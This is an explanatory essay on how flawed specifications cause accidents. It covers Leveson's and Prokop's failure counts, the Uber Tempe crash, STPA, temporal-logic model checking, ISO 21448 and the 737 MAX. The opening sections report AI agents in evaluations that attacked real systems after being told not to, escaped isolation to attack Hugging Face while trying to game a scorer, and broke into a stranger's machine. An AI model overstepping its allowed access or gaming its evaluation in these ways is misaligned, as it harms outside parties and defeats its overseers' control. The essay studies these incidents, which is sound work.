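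The rows do not all measure the same thing. For Opus 4.7, "continued" includes merely reading the target's pages, which accounts for most of the activity that remained after the notice. Within each test, though, prohibitions changed the model's behavior a lot, while facts about the target changed it little. An order not to attack is itself a limit, but a fact such as "this person is real" protects the person only if the model connects it to a limit it learned in training. Mythos 5 seems not to have made that connection while it was working on its task.

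One exception is a test in which Anthropic added a single line stating, as a fact rather than a prohibition, that the system was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it went on to look for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent result, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas AISI's additions appeared in a summary of an attack already under way. Timing and position may explain the difference, but neither investigation tested them against each other.

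Clearer instructions would therefore have helped, and the evaluators should have given them. A list of permitted systems is also better than a list of forbidden acts, since it excludes attacks that nobody thought to forbid. But the last row shows that clear wording is not enough. Three attacks still occurred in 25 runs after an explicit order, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would normally come in the prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary. Anthropic's reminder did come as a user's message, but it lost much of its effect within three turns, and Mythos 5's own run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

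Better training may help more than better wording of the limits. AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The models faced the same kinds of written limits, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

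It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not suspect one. GPT-5.5 also delivered no malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

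### What the agents were trying to do

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, AISI had done so deliberately, and OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment. He thought the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Martin fairly describes how the agents' access differed, but their motives, as far as anyone can reconstruct them, were more alike.

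In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking challenges. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, which is a form of reward hacking.

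The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check the records of their work and reject any answer they had reached improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents had guessed wrongly at their objective, partly from a published paper.

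They also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway, so a clearer statement of scope would have added nothing to what they already knew. METR's evidence is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the finding agrees with what AISI saw in Mythos 5, whose bad arguments all favoured continuing the task.

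Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish. If so, the errors come partly from a goal that was misstated in training, before anyone wrote a prompt. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

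Some of these incidents involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. The internal research model searched for other systems after the test software had shut down its target, and some of AISI's prompts made a proper solution look impossible. An agent in that position cannot reach its goal within its limits, and often has no instruction about which takes priority. A driverless car has a fallback manoeuvre for such situations. Anthropic tested a similar fallback by giving the research model a command to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In replays, the model used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

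An agent's instructions need to include a way to abort the task, and it has to work. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to abort, but the misconfigured test software did not let it. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

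## How much of the harm is due to the specification?

Most of the accidents described so far had more than one cause. At Warsaw, the braking logic was wrong, but the pilots also landed with too much tailwind. But Nancy Leveson writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that when software contributes to an accident, it has nearly always done what its requirements stated, and the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

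Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the example of an F-16 whose computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft stood on the runway. Nobody had required the software to check first for weight on the wheels. Another military aircraft released bombs and empty fuel tanks in an order that kept its load balanced, even when it was flying upside down, so a bomb could fall onto the wing, dent it and roll off.

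She repeated the claim in a magazine column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." If this is right, even thorough testing of software against its specification will prevent few accidents.

However, Leveson defines requirements flaws broadly. She includes cases where software does something harmful beyond what its requirements call for, which many engineers would call bugs. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* supports the claim partly with anecdotes, and its hard data come from a single study of errors that engineers found during testing.

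### What the early counts found

For a booklet first published in 1995, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists their primary causes. Inadequate specification accounted for 15 incidents (44%). Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

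The 34 incidents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), kept the analysis unchanged and describes its case studies as showing that obvious defects could have been prevented, so the selection probably favours clear design errors. However, some of the changes after commissioning may also have been specification errors, because a change can invalidate an assumption behind a rule that nobody edited, as Waymo's new prediction software did to its rule about school buses.

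Leveson relies on a study by Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). In 1993, Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. According to a 2017 blog summary of her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, together 54% of the total. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to what in the project had made that mistake likely.

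About half of the safety-related faults were in functions that existed but did not behave as the requirements specified, which seems to contradict Leveson. But Lutz traced most of these faults to people failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a requirement that nobody had written down. Others involved requirements that programmers had misunderstood, and misreading a correct requirement is not a specification error in the sense used here. Lutz's results therefore show that problems with requirements are common and dangerous, but not that the software usually met its requirements.

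Wrong values in conditions and limits were especially dangerous: 73% of these errors were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors.

Requirements errors were prominent in the 1993 data but rare in a later study of spacecraft in flight. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined 189 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Engineers responded to 44 of them by changing the flight software. They fixed only code in 15 cases and design logic in nine, and added new requirements in 11. None of the 11 corrected an existing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had already removed most of the requirements errors, which would explain the difference from the 1993 data.

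### Fifty-five aerospace failures

The largest recent count is in Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of them and stopped in the other 15%. In 22 incidents (40%), adding code for a situation the software did not handle could have prevented the problem. Prokop classed ten (18%) as ordinary programming errors. Many of the rest involved wrong data or commands.

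These figures support Leveson's view that software rarely fails the way a worn bearing does. They give less support to "virtually all". Prokop remarks that the software arguably performed exactly as programmed in all 55 cases, but a program with a typing error also performs as programmed, even if it doesn't meet its specification.

Experts also classify the same accident differently. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, included a function that the new rocket did not need. That function failed to convert a number that was too large for the new format, and the main and backup computers both shut down, as their designers had intended for any such error. Leveson attributes the loss to specification and design errors, while Prokop lists it as a programming error.

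Sources agree even less about the Mars Climate Orbiter, which entered the Martian atmosphere too low in 1999 because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. The official report blamed programmers for not following an interface document. The journalist James Oberg wrote that JPL had never specified the units. The developers said they had reused an equation from an earlier mission without noticing that it contained a conversion factor. Prokop classifies the error under data. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a review of more than two dozen mishaps, notes that attributing an accident unequivocally to software is sometimes difficult.

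Failures are even harder to sort by cause when the controller is learned. HSE's inspectors could compare a machine with a document that described what it should do, but no document describes which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. More failures should therefore come from sensing and learning, which lowers the share due to specification. But these systems also work in places that are harder to describe completely, which raises that share. We cannot tell from the old percentages which effect is larger.

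Newer incident data do not settle the question either. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, which rarely describe a controller's design in enough detail to separate specification errors from other causes. Even a manufacturer's own filing may not separate them, and Waymo's June 2026 report on construction zones did not.

### Is every failure a missing requirement?

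After an accident, someone can nearly always name a requirement that would have prevented it. For the lift with the stuck floor sensor, they could say the specification should have required a second sensor, or a review to catch a mistyped sensor number. By this reasoning, nearly every accident is a specification error, and Leveson's claim is true whatever the evidence.

An F-18 crashed after a mechanical failure caused data to reach its computer faster than the software could handle. Leveson counts this as a requirements flaw because nobody had designed the software to cope with the load or fail gracefully, but an investigator could just as reasonably blame the mechanical failure.

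Counting new requirements as evidence of earlier specification errors can overstate the number of errors. In four of the 11 spacecraft anomalies that led to new requirements, engineers were using software to compensate for hardware, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned, because software was the part they could still change from Earth.

The usual test is what a competent designer could have foreseen and written down before the accident. The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a clear case of a foreseeable omission, assuming that investigators identified the right cause. Sensors in its legs detected touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. Engineers already knew before the accident that these sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software probably treated the false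 signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

Prokop applied a similar test, asking whether each problem could reasonably have been known within the limits of a project. Nine of the 22 missing-code incidents failed the test. Counting only the 13 foreseeable omissions lowers the category's share of all incidents from 40% to 24%.

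The judgement is subjective, as Prokop says, and can be too lenient as well as too harsh. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Sensors fail often enough that safety engineers routinely plan for it, so a competent designer could surely have asked what the software would do with a false reading.

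People judging foreseeability after an accident already know the outcome. The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident, such as test results, earlier incidents and rival products. By that standard, the assumption that friendly aircraft would answer Patriot's queries was foreseeably wrong, because the equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises. Tesla could have foreseen the value of restricting Autosteer to certain roads before the Delray Beach crash, since General Motors was already selling a system with that kind of restriction.

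A designer who foresees a problem may still have good reason not to write a requirement for it. American courts sometimes judge negligence by a rule that makes a precaution obligatory when its cost B is less than the probability p of the harm times its size L:

B < pL

Suppose adding and testing a requirement costs $50,000 and prevents a problem that could destroy a $200 million spacecraft. If the problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the craft, the expected loss is $200,000 and the requirement is worth adding. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $20,000 and it is reasonable to leave the requirement out. Lutz and Mikulski found that most of the requirements missing from the spacecraft they studied concerned subtle or rare circumstances and would have been costly to identify in advance. They still thought thorough hazard analysis was worth its cost on systems this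 critical.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road where there was no designated crossing. The car was driving itself at 39 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 reports, including the NTSB's.

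The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and after each change it could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path. For some objects it could fall back on an assumed goal, such as continuing along a lane, but the designers had assigned no goal to "other" objects or to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left, the software therefore treated her as a stationary object in the car's lane and only slightly adjusted its plan. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle again and classified the situation as an emergency.

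The car then waited for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to give the software time to rule out false alarms and so reduce hard braking. The operator got no warning until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the car did not brake, because its designers had not programmed it to use emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable. They assumed that the operator would intervene. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

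By a rough calculation, removing the delay would have made the crash much less violent but might not have prevented it. Suppose the car held a steady 39 mph, its brakes took 0.3 seconds to act, and it then slowed by 7 metres per second each second. If it had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 21 mph. To stop in time, it had to start braking about 1.55 seconds before the impact. The car would have had time to stop if it had correctly predicted her path at any point in the first four seconds after detecting her.

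| Finding | Main assignment | Grounds for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No goal for pedestrians outside crossings | Specification | Few, because Uber knew that people crossed there |
| Labels that kept changing | Sensing | Dropping the earlier positions at each change was a design decision |
| One-second delay, and no braking once a crash was unavoidable | Specification | The car did what its designers chose, and they relied on the operator |
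| Operator looking away from the road | Person | Uber had removed the second operator and had no system for monitoring attention |
| No safety management system or formal safety plan | Organisation | Managers' decisions contributed to all the other findings |

Uber could easily have foreseen the harm from the missing goal for pedestrians. It trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers but did not allow for them in the software. The operators regularly encountered jaywalkers during testing, and the company's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times.

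The delay is harder to classify. Its designers knew that the car would lose a second and accepted this because a person was supervising, so in one sense they specified what they intended. But they also intended the car and operator together to avoid pedestrians, which required the operator to watch without being prompted. This domain assumption was false, and Uber had reason to doubt it. In September 2017, the NTSB had cited a driver's overreliance on automation in the fatal Tesla crash at Williston. The following month, Uber went from two operators per car to one.

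The operator had looked away from the road for 34% of the trip, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show, according to records. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state supervision. Hawley argues that the mistakes of Patriot crews began with decisions made years earlier. Applied here, that argument would shift much of the operator's share of the blame to Uber. Macrae similarly treats the technical, human and organisational failures as parts of one system.

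HSE's scheme gives each incident one primary cause. Under it, the NTSB would presumably have classified Tempe as an operation failure, and Leveson would have classified it as a specification failure. Any count that allows only one cause per accident depends on such choices. Suppose ten accidents each required both a specification error and an inattentive operator. Correcting the specification would have prevented all ten, and so would keeping the operators attentive, yet an analyst could attribute anywhere from none to all of them to the specification. A more useful measure is the share of accidents that a correct specification would have prevented, although the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%.

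### Who answers for the harm?

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, because she could have watched the road.

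Burton and colleagues distinguish two problems that such cases raise. A *responsibility gap* exists when nobody meets the normal conditions for deserving moral blame, because the people who helped cause the harm did not have robust control over it. A *liability gap* exists when the victims cannot get compensation for their losses. A case can have one without the other. For example, Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family without a court deciding how much blame the company deserved.

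When a machine causes harm by following its specification, the people who wrote the specification, approved it and put the machine on the road are candidates for blame if a competent designer could have foreseen the harm. The same is true of the designer of an unsafe bridge. At Tempe, the people who left out jaywalkers, added the delay and cut the number of operators all had some control. The difficulty was dividing the responsibility, as a jury did between Tesla and the driver in the Key Largo case.

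An organisation can also divide the work so finely that nobody has enough control to be clearly at fault. Leveson describes a 1999 launch in which a wrong constant in a Titan rocket's software left a military satellite in a useless orbit. Different companies and offices designed, entered and tested parts of the data, but no test used the constant that flew, and investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole process. Before launch, an engineer noticed that the rocket was reporting no rotation, although it should have detected the Earth's rotation. She left a voicemail and sent an email, but nobody resolved the problem in time. A responsibility gap can therefore arise even when the software has no autonomy or learning, and a company can reduce it by giving one person authority over the specification.

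The harder cases are those that no competent designer could have foreseen. Learned controllers may produce more of them, since nobody wrote the rule that led to the harm and the developers may be unable to predict what the system will do. But developers who know they cannot predict a system's behaviour may deserve blame for deploying it where unexpected behaviour could kill someone, even if they could not have foreseen the particular failure.

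People who are harmed can be compensated before anyone agrees on who is to blame. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to some defective products, a manufacturer can owe damages even if it was not careless. Burton and colleagues propose that the law should be neutral between technologies, so that it creates no perverse incentives to adopt or avoid any of them. If a hospital had to pay for a doctor's mistakes but not for a machine's, it would have a financial reason to buy the machine even if the doctor were safer.

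## How can a specification be checked before deployment?

Whether a designer could have foreseen an error depends partly on how carefully anyone looked for it. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that engineers need a specification before they can use testing, mathematical proof or monitoring. To find errors in the specification itself, engineers have to start from something else, such as the harm they want to prevent.

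### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part of a system, ask how it could fail and trace the effects on the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Some accidents involve no failure. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them all, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case in *STPA Handbook* to explain why they recommend a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps.

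The rule "slow down for standing water" resembles the one behind Waymo's flood recall. Applying STPA to it now illustrates the method, but what was missing is already known from the recall, so the example is not evidence that analysts would have found the error in time.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here death, injury and damage to the car. They also list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is "the car is in water too deep to drive through". Another is "the car is too close to the vehicle behind", because stopping has its own dangers. Heavy rain does not count as a hazard because the designers cannot control it. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must not enter water too deep to drive through". Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the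 list is meant to define what unsafe means.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. In this case, a weather service sends flood alerts to the company's operations centre, which can close roads to its cars. Each car's software receives camera images and road closures, and controls the motor and brakes. The software also has a process model, an internal representation of the world that includes the depth of the water ahead. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a gap. Here the software must determine whether water is too deep, but nothing in the diagram measures depth.

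The third step is to find unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which become the columns of a table.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken | Too early or too late | Ended too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for water | Car drives into deep water at full speed | Car slows for deep water but does not stop | Car brakes after its front wheels are in deep water | Car stops, then moves off while the water is still deep |
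| Company closes a road | Cars keep using a flooded road | Closure sends cars onto another road that is flooded | Cars have already entered when the closure arrives | Company reopens the road before the water drains |

The missing requirement appears in the column for actions taken, where Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check whether an action could be too weak. Braking is too weak if the car only slows down for deep water. Reversing that statement gives the requirement that the car must stop before water that may be too deep.

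Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, the reasons each unsafe action might occur. The software could correctly follow a rule that does not include stopping. It could wrongly classify the water as shallow because the camera shows only the surface. Notice of the closure could also reach the car too late or not at all.

The late closure leads to a further requirement. Suppose the flood alert arrives *a* minutes after the rain begins, the company takes *s* minutes to send the closure, and cars already in the area take *c* minutes to leave. If the road becomes impassable after *f* minutes, the closure protects every car only when

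a + s + c < f

In the invented Atlanta storm described earlier, the left side was 40 + 2 + 3 = 45 minutes, and the road flooded in 25 minutes. If the company cannot make the alert arrive sooner, the car must be able to stop without an alert.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, meaning that no fifth type exists. Analysts can still overlook situations in which an action is unsafe, such as deep water on a fast road. STPA also does not determine how likely deep water must be before the car should stop. That depends on comparing the harms of stopping and of driving on.

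Analysts can get stuck on the last step because it is not obvious when to stop looking for causes. In *STPA Step 4*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly to guide beginners and partly to help reviewers look for gaps.

### Do analysts find more hazards with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that traditional methods had found, and many more. They add that STPA cost much less and in some cases was the only method to reveal the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. Withholding the accident from the analysts avoids the problem of hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas are the method's main advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details.

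In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but people with little experience needed more time to carry it out. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

Teikari's 2014 review of methods for nuclear control systems, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, also reports that in some systems STPA had revealed faults that traditional methods had ignored. By contrast, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results from both. They took the STPA results from an earlier study, so knowledge gained there may have helped the later FMEA.

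Analysts matter as much as methods. An FMEA team that asks only how a camera or brake could break will miss the flood-rule error, since both worked. A more imaginative team could find it by treating "the car slows when it should stop" as a failure of the driving function. STPA makes this kind of failure harder to overlook.

Findings about the money, time and effort involved also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas claim large savings, the Stuttgart students were slower, and Sulaman (2014) judged the effort moderate in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*. A team that finds a missing requirement before building anything will save far more than the analysis costs. Experiments with students don't measure that saving because the students never have to rebuild a product.

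These results support using STPA for software and its interactions with people, alongside methods that are good at finding hardware failures. They do not show how many accidents STPA prevents. A longer list of requirements is useful only if it addresses dangers that would otherwise have remained in vehicles on the road.

### Applying STPA to AI systems

In 2025, several researchers tried STPA on AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. It considers losses ranging from ordinary harms to economic collapse and human extinction. For each part of a control loop, the paper provides prompts to help analysts think of ways that AI could make it go wrong. It then applies the prompts to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor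 chats.

An AI system can appear in the diagram as a controller, when it decides what to do, and as a controlled process, when people train and monitor it. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, a problem close to a specification error.

Barrett and colleagues analyze only a simple control system during operation. Their analysis does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. Cases like the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face therefore need further work. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI much more capable than people. They mention two other papers from 2025, by Mylius and by Ayvali, that apply STPA to AI.

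STPA is also harder to apply to language models. It treats a wrong belief as a possible cause of a wrong action, and the usual remedy is better information. In Anthropic's tests, making the internet look more real did not reduce Mythos 5's attacks, although an analyst would naturally blame the models' false belief that the internet was simulated. STPA includes a flawed way of choosing actions as a separate cause, but nobody can inspect a learned model's rule for choosing actions to see what is missing.

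### Writing a traffic rule in logic

STPA produces requirements in ordinary language. In a formal specification, engineers write them in mathematical logic. Temporal logic, the kind that deals with time, has the box □ for "at all times from now on", as in the minimum-distance rule, ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". The rule about staying stopped for a school bus could be:

□((stopped ∧ flashing) → (stopped U ¬flashing))

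The signs ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "implies" and "not". The formula means that whenever the car is stopped and the bus's lights are flashing, the car stays stopped until the lights are off. Sogokon and colleagues give a similar rule from the European Train Control System: after certain emergency brake commands, the brakes must stay on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the command.

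A program called a model checker searches the states that a model of the system can reach, looking for a sequence that breaks the formula. A small model of Waymo's school bus problem needs three yes-or-no facts, which give 2³ = 8 possible states. If making way for the bus takes precedence over staying stopped, the checker can return this sequence:

| Step | Car stopped | Lights flashing | Software calculates that the car is blocking the bus |
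|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

When the engineers reverse the order of the two rules, the model contains no sequence in which the car moves off while the lights are flashing. Testers could try a thousand encounters with buses and never see the calculation change at the wrong moment, but the checker examines every sequence in the model.

It would still report one problem, because the symbol U requires the lights to go off eventually, so the formula fails if they flash forever. Engineers can use a weaker form of "until" that allows this, but someone should first decide what a car should do behind a bus that has broken down with its lights on.

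The proof also applies only to the model. If the engineers had assumed that a car stopped for a bus would never calculate that it was blocking a bus, they would have left the second and third steps out of the model. The checker would then have found no way for the car to move off under the original order of rules, but the proof would not have applied to cars running Waymo's new prediction software. Sogokon and colleagues warn that the method depends critically on a model that represents the real system and a formula that matches the meaning of the written rule.

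The checker also cannot determine whether the rule is the right one. This formula applies only to cars that have already stopped, so a car that drives past every school bus at full speed satisfies it. A second formula could require the car to stop, but "eventually stopped" is not enough, because a car that passes the bus and stops at the end of its trip would satisfy it. Real-time logics can add a deadline, as in ◇[0,4] stopped, which means "stopped within 4 seconds", but a person still has to choose the number of seconds. In Jackson's relation, the checker can show that R follows from S and A, but people have to determine whether A is true and whether R is what they want.

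Even experts disagree about which rules are right. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, mathematically defined five rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind." Sogokon and colleagues note that critics objected to the focus on not causing accidents rather than on avoiding them altogether. The objection seems slightly unfair, since one of the other rules requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

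The choice of logic also determines which requirements a specification can express. Linear temporal logic, a common kind, can express that a car will eventually pull over, but not that pulling over always remains possible. A designer who needs the second requirement can use computation tree logic.

Formal methods take a lot of computation because the number of states in a model grows quickly. Three yes-or-no facts give eight states, but 30 give more than a billion, and real cars have continuous speeds and positions. Checkers can often group similar states, and engineers can simplify the model, though each simplification is another assumption. Sogokon and colleagues report that many engineers find the logic counter-intuitive and that industry has mostly reserved these methods for systems in which a failure would be extremely costly. One success is a driverless airport shuttle, but a shuttle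 on its own track is much easier to model than a car on a city street, where the result depends on assuming that the camera recognised the flashing lights.

### Searching for scenarios nobody has listed

People using STPA or a model checker can miss a situation that nobody thought to include. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, sets out a process for finding such situations and dealing with those already known. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction and that ISO 26262 leaves out.

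Under ISO 21448, such hazards can come from an insufficient specification, such as a rule that makes the car slow down where it should stop, or from insufficient performance, such as a camera that works as designed but produces a poor image when facing a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway feature in a city.

Engineers sort scenarios into four groups:

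| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Car slows and crosses a shallow puddle | Car slows but drives into deep water, after somebody has reported the problem |
| Unknown | Car would cope with a situation nobody has considered | Car would cause harm in a situation nobody has considered |

When a car's developers know of an unsafe scenario, they change the design or restrict where the car can operate, then test whether the change worked. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and varied road testing. The company can release the car when it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and it must keep watching for new scenarios afterwards.

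Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but engineers can estimate how often new ones will appear. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and 40 types of event have each occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is then about

40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

If the fleet meets 1,000 unusual events a day, about four of the next day's events should be new to it. The estimate does not show how many will be dangerous. It also assumes that the next day's driving resembles the test driving, which is a poor assumption when a company expands to a city with different weather.

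Under ISO 21448, manufacturers have to choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard does not set one level for every vehicle, so two companies could follow the same process and release cars with different levels of risk. Rarer dangerous scenarios also take more driving or simulation to find.

A design change can also make a previously safe scenario unsafe, as apparently happened with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses. The earlier evidence that the scenario was safe then no longer applies.

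### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assessment left behind by the design

Boeing engineers changed a limit in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) while developing the 737 MAX, but did not fully update the safety assessments to reflect the change. MCAS was software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air.

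In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Maintenance staff had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS used only that sensor. The investigation by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that Boeing had originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down.

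KNKT gives a movement of 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. We can use that rate to calculate how much the change mattered.

| | Original limit | Raised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum movement in one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach it | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Uncorrected activations needed to cover 4.2° | 7 | 2 |

Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a problem within 3 seconds, in line with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MCAS would have finished moving the stabiliser within that time under the original limit, but under the raised limit it could continue for another 6 seconds, so far more depended on what the pilot did.

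Boeing considered an unwanted movement of 2.5 degrees on paper but tested only 0.6 degrees in the simulator. It also did not simulate a faulty sensor triggering MCAS, a failure that would have set off other alarms at the same time. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

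On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than 2 seconds. But he did not use the electric trim switch, which moves the stabiliser back, until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds. His first response therefore fit the 3-second assumption, but the response needed to undo the movement took longer. Each use of the switch reset MCAS, which could activate again 5 seconds later. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too short to undo the MCAS movements, which accumulated until the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the regulations.

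Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of the system, to recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely, which shows that pilots could recover but not that Boeing could rely on them to do so.

Official reports agree that Boeing did not update all the relevant documents after the change. KNKT found that Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment afterwards but did not update the stabiliser's system safety assessment. Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the higher limit and updated another description of the system, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the new limit.

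The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that the hazard and safety assessments were "not consistently updated" and that Boeing's design assumptions had not received adequate review. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that a later US government audit found key assumptions about pilots missing from the safety assessment Boeing submitted, so reviewers could not question them.

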